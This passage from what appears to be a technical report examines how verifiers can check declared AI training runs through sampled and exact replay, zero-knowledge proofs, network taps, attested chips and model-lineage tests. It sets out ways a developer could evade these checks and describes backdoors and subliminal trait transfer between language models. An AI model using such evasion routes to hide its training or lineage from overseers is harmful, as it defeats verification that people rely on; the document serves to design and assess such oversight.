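The formula slightly understates the chance of detection because it allows for replaying the same segment twice, which a verifier would not do. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the exact formula for drawing without repetition. If five of 200 training steps are false and the verifier draws ten, the chance of detection is 22.8 per cent, while the simpler formula gives 22.4 per cent.

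Replaying 299 segments takes little compute if the run is divided into many short ones. On 1,000 H100s, the example protein run lasts a little over three weeks. If the developer divides it into 10,000 segments of about three and a half minutes each, 299 replays use three per cent of the run's compute and take about 17 hours on the same chips. The difficulty is storing a checkpoint for each segment. As Xia and colleagues explain, a checkpoint must hold everything that affects the next step, including the position in the data, the state of the random number generator and the running averages the training program keeps for each weight. For a model with ten billion weights, the weights and two such averages take up about 120 gigabytes at ordinary precision, so 10,000 checkpoints would fill 1.2 petabytes.

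*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reduces the storage by having the developer commit to its checkpoints with a Merkle root after each pass through the data. The verifier then draws some segments, and the developer deletes the others. In their tests, this cut storage by a factor of between 5 and 17. It also creates a weakness, because the formula only holds if the developer cannot learn which segments are drawn before it has committed to the whole run. If the verifier announces a fixed number of draws as training proceeds, the developer knows after the last one that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently with the same probability, so that the developer cannot predict future draws from past ones.

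They tested replay on three small models with between 100,000 and 500,000 weights. One separated signal from background in particle physics data, one told cats from dogs, and one compressed images of handwritten digits. Each went through its data 25 times, which matters for scientific models because a replay, unlike a memorisation test, does not depend on how often the model has seen an item. The verifier trained a reference model of its own and compared the two runs' gradients, which are the adjustments to the weights that each batch calls for. It then replayed ten segments of 50 steps. Including control experiments, the study covered 2,700 honest and dishonest runs. The main experiment gave these results, where an F1 score of 1 would mean no errors of either kind:

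| Model | Honest runs rejected | Dishonest runs accepted | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 0% | 4.4% | 0.966 |
| Cats and dogs | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.906 |
| Handwritten digits | 0% | 3.7% | 0.976 |

The verifier rejected every run with corrupted gradients or labels, because the corruption affected all the segments. It wrongly passed only runs in which the developer had skipped part of the training and invented the record for it. When the invented part was ten per cent of the run, 31 to 47 per cent of these runs passed, depending on the model, compared with the 35 per cent the formula predicts. When it was 30 per cent, two to four per cent passed, and when it was 50 per cent, none did. Comparing gradients was almost useless for detecting invented records. Given two runs, the best statistical detector correctly identified the one with the invented record at most 56 per cent of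 the time.

The whole procedure used 1.5 to 2.3 times the computing resources needed to train the model again, nearly all of them for the verifier's reference run. That is too much for a 10²⁴ FLOP protein run, but the ten replays took less than 1.5 seconds and could be used without the rest of the procedure. Nguyen and colleagues did not test undeclared data directly, but they expect a training run that used it to fail a replay, because the verifier trains only on the declared data.

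In the formula, s is the share of segments that are false, which can differ greatly from the amount of undeclared training. If a developer puts undeclared text in every tenth batch, every segment is false, so one replay should be enough to detect it. But a developer could also hide a lot of training between two consecutive checkpoints and report everything else truthfully. Only one segment would then be false, and in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the chance of drawing any particular segment was only between 1.5 and 12 per cent. Verifiers therefore have to combine random replays with the search for unusually large weight changes, which is most likely to succeed when a developer has concentrated a lot of training in one segment.

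Targeting suspicious segments can also save work, but not reliably. Xia and colleagues ranked training steps by how unusual the reported loss and weight changes were. In a seven-billion-weight language model, the top 15 per cent of steps included 60 per cent of the steps where the developer had used the wrong learning rate, but at most 20 per cent of those where it had skipped the update. On a smaller model, targeting cut audit time by 49 to 67 per cent when the ranking worked and raised it by 38 per cent when it did not. Because the developer supplies the figures used for the ranking and could smooth them, Xia and colleagues have the developer seal the records before the draw and keep some of the draws random.

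### Telling rounding errors from cheating

The sampling formula assumes that a replay always exposes a false segment, but whether it does depends on the tolerance. In the cats-and-dogs model, rounding on the graphics chip varied so much that the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 of the distance the weights had moved. Near the top of that range, a segment could be mostly wrong and still pass, and one partly invented segment did pass.

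The verifier can force the chips to produce identical results every time, as the next section describes. *OVIG* instead measures how much honest replays differ and rejects larger differences. After replaying a segment, each verifier in a committee computes the gradient twice on the same batch, once at the weights the developer reported and once at the weights from the replay. It compares the two gradients number by number and checks the whole spread of differences against a limit, because a single overall distance could average away a large change to a few weights.

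The limit is three times the value obtained from honest replays on ten types of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, to leave a safety margin. The tests covered two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. Even without the margin, the method wrongly rejected at most 0.43 per cent of honest steps. In the segments the committee opened, it caught every instance of four kinds of cheating: dropping part of a batch, reusing old gradients, computing at lower precision and altering the input data.

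In a harder test, the researchers used examples from outside the declared dataset to influence the training of Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights. They tried to change 100 chosen predictions while staying within the limits of a given check. Under a memorisation check, they changed 86 per cent of the predictions. A comparison of weights, modelled on proof of learning, stopped them when the verifier compared every step, but they changed all 100 when segments were 2,000 steps long. Under the gradient comparison, they changed none at either segment length. The memorisation check was a simplified version of the one by Choi and colleagues, without the replays or the search for large weight changes. The attack also sought a much subtler effect than teaching a protein model to write English, so a comparison of weights might still be adequate in that case.

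In most of these experiments the developer adjusted only a small part of an existing model, about 25 million weights for Qwen3-4B. Nobody has shown that the same limits hold when a developer trains a large model from scratch. The limit also has to suit the data. A limit calibrated on mathematical problems wrongly rejected 1.1 per cent of honest segments from a general instruction dataset, even with the safety margin. At that rate, an honest developer would have a 48 per cent chance of failing at least one of 59 independent replays. A verifier would have to calibrate the limit on the declared data and repeat any failed replay before accusing the developer.

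The reported overhead is low, at 14.3 per cent on top of training, when a committee of five replays five per cent of a million-step run. With segments of 2,000 steps, that means 25 replays. By the sampling formula, 25 replays have a 93 per cent chance of catching a developer that falsified ten per cent of the segments, but only a 22 per cent chance if it falsified one per cent. *OVIG* compensates by requiring the developer to pay a deposit in advance, which it loses if a replay fails. This could deter a contractor that wants to save on computing, but it would do little to deter a government that values a secret language model far more than any deposit. A verifier facing a state would need hundreds of replays instead.

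Even hundreds of successful replays would not reveal training that the developer left out of the transcript. Xia and colleagues note that an audit confirms only that the checked parts agree with the sealed record, not how much computing the developer did. The developer of the protein model could copy a checkpoint, train the copy on web pages and omit that training from the transcript, and every declared segment would still replay correctly. Scher and Thiergart propose having individual chips occasionally save a snapshot of their memory, or a hash of it, ideally signed by the chip. The verifier could then check each snapshot against the transcript, and one taken during the hidden training would not match. Scher and Thiergart estimated that such logging was one to five years away.

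## Exact replay, zero-knowledge proofs and attested chips

A replay check needs a tolerance only because two honest runs rarely end with identical weights. If they did, the verifier could demand an exact match instead of deciding how large a difference is suspicious.

### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store the numbers in a model with limited precision and round after almost every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result, even when every step follows the rules of the format. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, the first sum is 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

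An AI chip splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes. The order in which it combines their results affects rounding, and that order depends on the chip's design and sometimes on which lane finishes first. Each training step contains an enormous number of such sums and starts from the weights the last step left, so the differences carry over. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other causes of differences. Some programs compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's chips treat numbers very close to zero as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same random seed produces different random numbers on different makes of chip, and changing the number of chips in a cluster can change the order in which the training program reads the data.

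A tolerance wide enough to allow for all this also lets through any undeclared change whose effect is no larger. Donaghy and colleagues object to approximate checks for this reason, since a few added records can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. Such small additions are less of a concern for the verifier of the protein run, because a few sentences would teach a protein model almost no English. An exact check would still help the verifier, because it would remove the need to calibrate a tolerance for each kind of data.

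### A training run that anyone can repeat exactly

In September 2026, the company Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, together with everything needed to repeat its training bit for bit on ordinary hardware. Most training software has a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine but not on a different type of chip. Gensyn's library, RepOps, gives the same result on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. It computes every sum in one fixed order and uses one rounding convention everywhere. Where machines differ in what they can do, it uses only what the least capable one supports. It computes each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence, so the number does not depend on how the chips divide the work.

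The run used 48 H100s for 27.8 days and covered 400 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics in 80,957 steps. After each step, the training program hashed the weights, the gradients, the batch and the running averages it keeps for each weight. Gensyn published these hashes along with the dataset, the training code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

An auditor needs only one machine to check a step. The audit program works one at a time through the batches that the 48 chips processed in parallel, adding the gradients in the order the cluster used. It then updates the weights, hashes the result and compares the hash with the published one. For most of the run, a step took the cluster 28 seconds, which is about 22 minutes of work for one H100. Checking all the steps between two checkpoints takes one H100 about a day and a half, or a slower machine longer.

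Donaghy and colleagues found that this exactness slowed training to about one fifth of the speed of standard software on six servers with eight chips each, and to about one seventh on a single server. These figures exclude the hashing, which added six seconds to every step. With hashing included, the six servers were 6.7 times slower than standard software, but the team expects that computing the hashes on the AI chips themselves will remove nearly all of the added time. At a fivefold slowdown, the example protein run would take about four months instead of a little over three weeks.

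Making the training reproducible also reduced the model's quality. At the usual 16-bit precision, the reproducible software was twelve times slower than the standard version on one server, so the team did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit integers. By the end of training, the model's loss was about 0.2 higher than in a comparison run that used the ordinary format.

Much of this overhead comes from the requirement that any type of machine can repeat the run. A verifier with the same type of chip as the developer could settle for ordinary determinism, which adds far less overhead. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports measurements on a seven-billion-weight model trained on eight H100s. Forcing identical results slowed training by 1.6 per cent with passages of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 per cent with passages of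 8,192. The paper does not solve the problem for every way of dividing a model among chips. When several chips share a single matrix multiplication, the settings that guarantee a fixed order of addition cut communication speed between them by 64 to 89 per cent.

### What an exact match proves

If a step replays exactly, the declared batch, code and earlier weights produced the later weights. Adding a single sentence to the batch would change the gradients and almost certainly the hash. If auditors replay every step, starting from the random weights the seed generates, they have shown that the final model depends only on the declared inputs. For this one model, that would settle all five claims in the protein developer's declaration.

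Many auditors can share the work because each step starts from the hash that ended the previous one. One person can check steps 1 to 100 and another steps 101 to 200, and their results connect if they have the same hash at step 100. About 810 such stretches cover OPEN-1B. This suits a public release, where anyone who doubts a stretch can repeat it. A rival state would probably count only the steps that it or an ally had replayed, since some of the volunteers might work for the developer. If it replays only a sample, the detection formula for random replays still applies, but exact replay exposes every false segment it lands on, which the formula otherwise has to assume.

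Exact hashes also make disputes easier to settle. If two parties repeat the run and end with different weights, they can compare hashes halfway through, then halfway through the part that contains the first disagreement, and so on. For a run of 80,957 steps, they need at most 17 comparisons to find the first step where they differ, and a referee has to repeat only that step. Such schemes work as long as at least one party is honest (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026).

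Requiring an exact match makes verification more sensitive to hardware faults. Chips occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such event per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. The protein run would use about 555,000 chip-hours, so an honest developer could expect between six and 56 steps that do not replay. The verifier would have to excuse a few isolated mismatches, and a dishonest developer could try to pass off a false step as one of them. No statistical test yet reliably distinguishes false steps from hardware errors.

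For a suspicious state, the larger obstacle is that RepOps is proprietary. The verifier has to run the library to reproduce the hashes, and it would want to read the source code first, for the same reason it has to read the developer's preprocessing code. The states could instead write a second library to the same specification. Because the order of every addition is fixed, any difference between the two libraries would show up in the hashes.

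### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Exact replay requires the developer to show the verifier its batches, code and weights, or at least to load them onto a machine that both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer keep them. The developer would prove that the committed data and weights, put through the agreed training step, gave the committed result, and the verifier would learn nothing else. In outline, such a proof works like this:

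1. The developer commits to the data and the weights.
2. It rewrites the training step as a long list of equations between whole numbers. For functions that are hard to express this way, it uses a table of permitted inputs and outputs.
3. It carries out the step and records every intermediate value, so that all the equations hold.
4. It answers random challenges about those values. If any equation is false, it will almost certainly fail.

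The random challenges save the verifier from redoing the arithmetic. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. To check that C is the product of A and B, the verifier can pick a random column of numbers r, multiply B by r and then A by the result, and compare the answer with C times r. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, computing the full product takes a trillion multiplications of individual numbers, while the check takes about 300 million. Proof systems use a related method, the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a sum of a million terms to 20 short rounds of question and answer.

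These shortcuts depend on exact arithmetic. If the chip rounds, the two sides of the check can disagree even when C is correct, because they add the same numbers in different orders. Existing systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first. The proof then applies to the converted calculation rather than the one the chips performed, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to establish what happened in a particular data centre.

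Such proofs are also new. *zkDL* (2023) described itself as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a review, reports that zkDL could prove one update of a network with ten million weights in under a second. It also notes that proofs of training generally do not hide the training procedure, because the verifier's program has to contain it.

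Proofs for larger models take much longer. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning for a model with 3 to 13 billion weights takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving is slow partly because AI chips are built for fast low-precision arithmetic, while many proof systems use whole numbers about 256 bits long. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one step of a seven-billion-weight model, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes of memory, so the chip has to work through the layers one at a time.

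At 1,000 times the normal duration, a proof covering the whole protein run would occupy the same 1,000 chips for about 63 years. This estimate is probably too low, because the fine-tuning in these tests changes only a small add-on and leaves the main weights fixed. The developer can therefore commit to the main weights once and reuse the commitment, which isn't possible in ordinary training because every weight changes at every step.

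Baker and colleagues estimated a much higher overhead, about 500,000 times. They divided a 13-billion-weight model's normal text generation speed, 668 tokens per second, by the speed of a system that took 803 seconds per proof, counting one token per proof. That is reasonable for a chatbot that generates one token at a time and needs a new proof for each. However, Xia and colleagues describe the same 803-second proof as covering a passage of 2,048 tokens, and a model in training processes a whole passage at once. The measured factor of 1,000 is therefore a better guide to the overhead for training. Proving every step of a large run is infeasible at either overhead.

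### Spot proofs and network taps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that nobody can afford to prove a whole run and propose to prove randomly chosen pieces of it. Their design combines commitments, recordings of network traffic and zero-knowledge proofs:

1. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that commits it to the dataset, the starting weights and a full specification of the training step.
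2. The verifier picks random records from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification.
3. During the run, the chips compute Merkle roots of six intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step. The developer publishes these roots in a chain, so that it cannot later alter an earlier one.
4. Devices on the cables between servers, called network taps, hash the traffic.
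5. Once the chain is frozen, the verifier reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the developer has to prove. The developer repeats those calculations and supplies the proofs.

The verifier needs the taps because the developer produces all the other evidence and could otherwise publish a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place. With the taps, the intermediate results in the developer's proofs have to match data that crossed the cables while the verifier's own device was recording. The verifier can also detect extra training steps by counting exchanges between servers, since the servers in a large run exchange gradients or other results at every step.

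The proofs describe the chips' real arithmetic, including the rounding, which rules out the matrix shortcut. Instead, the developer proves 4,605 randomly chosen entries in each result, each with its full sequence of multiplications and additions. If one per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses them all is about 1 in 10²⁰.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a 405-billion-weight model on a budget of $100 million. Most of the added cost comes from forcing the chips to give identical results, which slows them down. They think a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, which would be mid-2029.

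The estimate includes only a modest number of proofs. The suggested mix costs about $326,000 and consists mainly of checks on single operations, at about $12 each, with ten proofs of a complete training step. Proving a complete step takes 1,024 chips about seven hours and costs $14,000. If the developer might cheat anywhere in the calculation, the estimated cost rises to $7 million to $14 million for 500 to 1,000 proofs, which alone is 7 to 14 per cent of the budget. Even then, a sample of 1,000 steps out of 100,000 has only a one per cent chance of including a particular false step.

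The verifier can detect some kinds of cheating with less computation. If the developer feeds undeclared records into the recorded steps, the verifier can open the inputs of randomly chosen steps and check that they belong to the committed dataset. It must open as many steps as it would have to replay at random for the same chance of detection. A developer that recorded honest inputs but falsified a later part of the step would pass this check, so the more computationally demanding proofs are still necessary.

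For a narrow model, the most useful part of the design may be the claims that a developer can attach to its commitment. The developer could promise that the run will use at most a set number of FLOP, or that a public classifier will flag less than a stated share of the data. The proofs then show that the run stayed within these limits. If the classifier were a text detector, a hospital or drug company could show that its data contained almost no prose without opening any records to a foreign inspector. This evidence would be only as reliable as the detector, and how well it would detect deliberately disguised text is unknown. The design also keeps the model's architecture secret. That suits a company, but a state may want to know the architecture before it agrees that the model is narrow.

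This design is for the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every input. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several sites, or models that send each token to a few specialised parts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and consider the riskiest to be proving a complete training step in the chips' own arithmetic, including the pass that calculates how to change the weights. Nobody has demonstrated this even for a model with a million weights, and if it turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

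The taps also need work. A verifier has to match the bytes on a cable to particular numbers in the model, and Nvidia's communication software does not send them in a stable, documented format. No openly designed tap can yet hash traffic at the 400 gigabits per second the design requires. Baker and colleagues find taps attractive because operators could add them to existing chips, but they also consider analyzing the recorded traffic an unsolved problem.

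Taps between servers also miss the traffic inside a server. During the protein run, eight H100s in one server could perform about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, just below the draft agreement's reporting threshold, without sending anything past a tap.

### Attestation by trusted chips

Until a suitable tap exists, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have the cluster's programmable network cards do the recording and sign the results. They consider this weaker than a tap the verifier owns, because it relies on attestation, in which a chip certifies its own work.

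An attesting chip contains a unique secret key, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key. When the chip starts, it hashes the software it loads. The verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hashes. The signature shows that a genuine chip loaded software with those hashes, and the random number shows that the signature is new. The verifier then compares the hashes with those of a program it has read and approved.

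A signature on the software alone provides no evidence about the training data. To provide it, the approved program must also hash each batch and checkpoint and record the hashes in a signed log. The log must have no gaps, because the chip could do anything during a period the log didn't cover. If the program, data and checkpoints all appeared in such a log, the verifier would have evidence for every claim in the protein declaration, using a small fraction of the computation that a cryptographic proof requires.

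The verifier would also have to trust the chip's makers and certifiers. The company that designed the chip could have left a way to forge signatures, the factory could have altered the design, and whoever holds the certification keys could certify a fake chip. A Chinese inspector relying on Nvidia's signatures would be trusting a firm under American jurisdiction, and an American inspector would have the same problem with a Chinese chip. The verifier also depends on the chip's physical defences, because the developer keeps the chip in its own building for months or years. Researchers with physical access have already broken the protections of secure hardware in current commercial use.

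Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain why commercial security features tend to fall short of what a treaty needs. Chip companies design them for less determined attackers and hurry to release new products, while their customers can seldom judge how secure a chip is. Aarne and Petrie propose a separate guarantee processor, housed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would monitor the instructions and data that enter and leave the AI chip and could issue signed statements about what the chip has done. It could also block work that breaks an agreed rule, so a state that accepts the device for verification might still object to it as a means of control.

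To agree on such a processor, rival states could review an existing design together or develop a new one, with each side justifying its choices to the other. If they trusted each other too little for that, each bloc could build its own processor and put both in every device. The device would lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed, so a backdoor in one would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. The enclosure could have two layers on the same principle. Aarne and Petrie expect the enclosure to be the harder part, because engineers can check a processor's logic mathematically but have no comparable method for physical defences.

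A factory could build devices that differ from a sound design, so Aarne and Petrie want inspectors from each bloc in the factories and detailed tests on a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one device in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. They would probably catch cheating in large training runs, because evading a limit on training would require many compromised chips, but stealing a finished model might require only one.

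*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. It ranks proof of training and on-chip metering among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms it covers. It recommends chip enclosures that reliably reveal tampering, a more modest standard than tamper-proof hardware. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals that work this way, and such enclosures might be enough to deter a state that expected regular visits.

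### Choosing between them

The three approaches differ most in what the developer has to reveal and whom the verifier has to trust.

| | Exact replay | Zero-knowledge spot proofs | Attested chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier sees | Data, code and weights for the replayed steps, unless a trusted machine hides them | Hashes, the number of layers and the approximate size of the model | Signed hashes and whatever else the approved program reports |
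| Added cost | About five times slower on mixed hardware; 1.6 to 8.2 per cent in tests on identical chips | An estimated 2 to 10 per cent, more with many whole-step proofs | Small for existing security features; not settled for guarantee processors |
| What it requires | Reproducible software that both sides can inspect, and somewhere to run it | Identical results from the developer's chips, and taps on the cables | Trust in the designer, the factory, the keys and the enclosure |
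| How far along it is | Complete for a model with 1.61 billion weights | A design, with a proof of concept perhaps in 2029 | Commercial versions exist; versions fit for a treaty are about five to eight years away |

Exact replay is the obvious choice for a protein model trained on public data, because the developer has to protect only its code and weights. The inspectors could use the same type of chip and avoid the fivefold slowdown. A hospital that trains on patients' scans has a much stronger reason to wait for zero-knowledge proofs, or to accept attested chips if its government trusts the manufacturer.

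These methods, like the replay of samples, cannot detect work on machines outside the proof, such as a language model trained in another building. Aarne and Petrie raise the same problem for guarantee processors, since a state could secretly make chips without them or stockpile older chips. They propose a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, and expect intelligence agencies to search for anything missing from it. The declared chips could also do undeclared work while reported as idle, which a verifier can try to rule out by accounting for all the computing those chips could have done.

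## Checking the starting weights and the training objective

Even if a training run used only protein sequences and a verifier can reproduce it exactly, the resulting model may still have general abilities. The starting weights may have come from a language model, or a language model may have supplied some of the answers during training. The code may also have optimised something besides the declared task. A verifier therefore has to check the starting weights, any other models used during training and the training objective.

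### Confirming a random start

Training from scratch begins with random weights, usually drawn from a bell curve or a uniform range whose width depends on the size of the layer. A statistical test can compare the starting weights with the declared distribution, but Choi and colleagues warn that such tests are loose enough for a developer to exploit. The verifier should instead regenerate the weights from the hash-derived seed and require every weight to match.

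Random starting weights prove little unless the run continued from them. A developer could declare random weights and then attach the record of a run that began from a language model. The weights would change abruptly where the two records meet, and a replay of that segment would fail. The verifier should therefore replay the first segment and any segment with an unusually large change, even if the random draw does not select them.

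### Testing for descent from a known model

If the developer cannot show a random start, the verifier can test whether the weights descend from a model it already has. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, based such a test on the units in a network's hidden layers, which each compute one intermediate number. The order of the units makes no difference to the output. Random starting weights make each unit slightly different from the others, and further training rarely erases these differences. The test has three steps:

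1. The verifier pairs each unit in a layer of one model with a similar unit in the same layer of the other.
2. It checks whether the pairs line up, so that the first unit matches the first, the second matches the second and so on.
3. It calculates a p-value, the probability that two models with separate random starts would line up at least this well by chance, and combines the results from all the layers.

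Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 public models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, descended from Llama 2 but had since trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the test did not identify them as related.

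The p-values are exact regardless of the training data, provided that the two models have the same design and the training method treats all units alike, as standard methods do. A developer can hide the relationship from this basic test by disguising the weights, without changing the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that handles disguised weights and models of different designs. Its p-values have no mathematical guarantee, but they behaved as expected on 141 unrelated pairs and were close to zero for every related pair. They remained very small even after the researchers replaced one of a model's 32 blocks and trained the replacement from scratch. The researchers replaced only one block at a time, so a state that rebuilt more of the model might still escape detection.

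Other tests need only the model's outputs, so they can be used when a developer refuses to hand over its weights. *Witness Overlap* (2026) evaluated an existing test of this kind on 176 language models. It found 146 of 160 parent–descendant pairs and raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs. At that rate, comparing an honest developer's model with 10,000 known models would produce about four false alarms. A test with exact p-values and a threshold of 10⁻⁸ would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising any false alarms across all those comparisons.

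Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tested whether one language model descends from another and obtained exact p-values from the suspected descendant's outputs alone. A language model remembers its most recent training examples slightly better than its earliest ones, and its descendants inherit this pattern. In tests on more than 40 descendants of two public model families, the p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The verifier also needs the ancestor's training data in their original order, which few developers publish, and the ancestor's developer must have shuffled the data at random.

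Output-based tests often identify the right model family but pick the wrong model within it. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared each of five models with 33 possible ancestors. The documented ancestor ranked first for one model and second for the other four, each time behind a relative from the same developer. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a short list of models instead of a single one. With two true relatives among 50 candidates, the list included both 96 per cent of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. Confusion within a family matters little here, because the verifier only needs to know whether any ancestor is a language model.

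These experiments all compared language models with one another. A protein model that accepts only amino acids may be unable to process the text that output-based tests rely on, so the verifier would probably need the weights. A lineage test also cannot detect descent from a model that the verifier has never seen, such as a state's secret language model. *modelDNA* (2026) notes two further gaps in methods that reconstruct family trees from weights: undocumented merges, in which a developer blends the weights of several models, and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher if it had its own random starting weights.

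### Continuing an existing scientific model

Many honest developers will want to start from an existing protein model to save computing. The verifier can check the starting model's hash to confirm that it is the declared one, but also has to know how that model was trained. If it was trained from an earlier model, the verifier has to know how that one was trained too, and so on back to a verified random start.

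The verifier can check each ancestor once and reuse the result for later runs. False alarms still add up along the chain, and a single falsely declared run undermines every model descended from it.

Models from before the agreement are harder to verify, because their developers had no reason to commit to the data or keep a full transcript. The verifier can test whether a model descends from known language models, but cannot rule out descent from an unknown one. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the lower limit for further training applies even to an old model trained only on protein data. A developer might find it easier to train from random weights than to prove where the old ones came from, even though this would take more compute.

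### Text encoders, teachers and synthetic data

Some scientific models accept written instructions, such as a request for an enzyme that tolerates heat. To build one, a developer can attach an existing language model, called a text encoder, which turns the words into numbers. The developer usually freezes the encoder so that training does not change its weights. The verifier can confirm this by hashing the weights before and after the run, but the finished system still contains a language model. If the encoder is public, the developer gains little by including it because they could have used it anyway. A private encoder needs its own declaration and ancestry check.

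An outside model can also act as a teacher by producing training data. This is common in protein science, where experiments have determined far fewer structures than developers want for training. *SeedFold* (2025) expanded its training set from about 180,000 experimental structures to 26.5 million structures, most of them predicted with the weights of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's structure model. *SimpleFold* (2025) combined about 160,000 experimental structures with up to 8.6 million predicted ones, keeping only predictions with high confidence scores. A ban on synthetic data would therefore block much legitimate work.

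The verifier can instead ask for the teacher, its settings and its inputs, then rerun the teacher on a random sample of the inputs and compare the outputs with the dataset. As with a private dataset, checking a few hundred records is usually enough to detect that one per cent of the data came from somewhere else. A structure model such as AlphaFold2 has no knowledge of English to pass on, but a language model that generates data for a protein run does, and its influence may be hard to see in the data.

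Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered that a model can pass on a trait to another model through data that appear unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and train a student model on the rest. When they then ask the student to name its favourite animal, it often chooses the cat. Cloud and colleagues saw this effect when teacher and student came from the same model, but not when a GPT-4.1 teacher produced the numbers for a Qwen student. Their theoretical explanation is that, under certain conditions, imitating any of the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting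 weights towards the teacher as a whole.

Later experiments found that shared starting weights greatly strengthen the effect but are not necessary for it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, and the Llama student in only a few per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction for three animals.

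Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials on small models and counted the students that ended with a stronger preference than every untreated student. With the same starting model, 97 per cent did, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19 per cent did, and their median gain was 0.8 points, although the largest gain was 61 points.

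The effect can also transmit skills. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters in a phrase and collected its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, after removing anything about letters or spelling. A student that started from the same model and trained on these answers improved its counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. A student that started from a different model did not improve, although it could learn the task from direct examples. *Beyond Owls* also tested a skill that the student lacked entirely, predicting the outputs of a small random network. The student learned part of this skill when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word, but only the answer format when it trained on the teacher's text alone.

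It is uncertain how much of this applies to a protein run. Nief and colleagues found that the effect usually weakened or vanished when the prompt changed between training and testing. It also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues produced it while training all the weights. None of these experiments involved teaching English to a protein model that began from random weights. The results suggest that a verified random start would make this route much weaker when the teacher only writes the data.

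Shared starting weights mattered much less when the teacher was used during training. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student generated continuations of ordinary documents and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and an inspector reading the training text would have found no mention of the animal. The teacher's influence came through the training objective, so the verifier has to look for it in the code.

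The verifier can also test for a suspected teacher afterwards. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measured how much more probable each candidate teacher's answers had become to the student since an earlier checkpoint. This identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students in their controlled tests. Without the earlier checkpoint, the measure was right at most 29 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. The verifier of a declared run has the checkpoints, but would still have to guess the likely teachers. Rawat and colleagues tested only language models with a single teacher in the last stage of training.

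### Reading the training objective

In code, the objective takes the form of a loss function, and the core of it is often one line. Three common scientific tasks look roughly like this:

| Task | What the model receives | Simplified loss |
|---|---|---|
| Masked-sequence prediction | A protein with some letters hidden | `mean(-log(probability_of_true_letter))` |
| Structure prediction | A sequence and noisy atom positions | `mean((predicted_positions - true_positions)**2)` |
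| Weather forecasting | The current state of the atmosphere | `mean((forecast - later_observation)**2)` |

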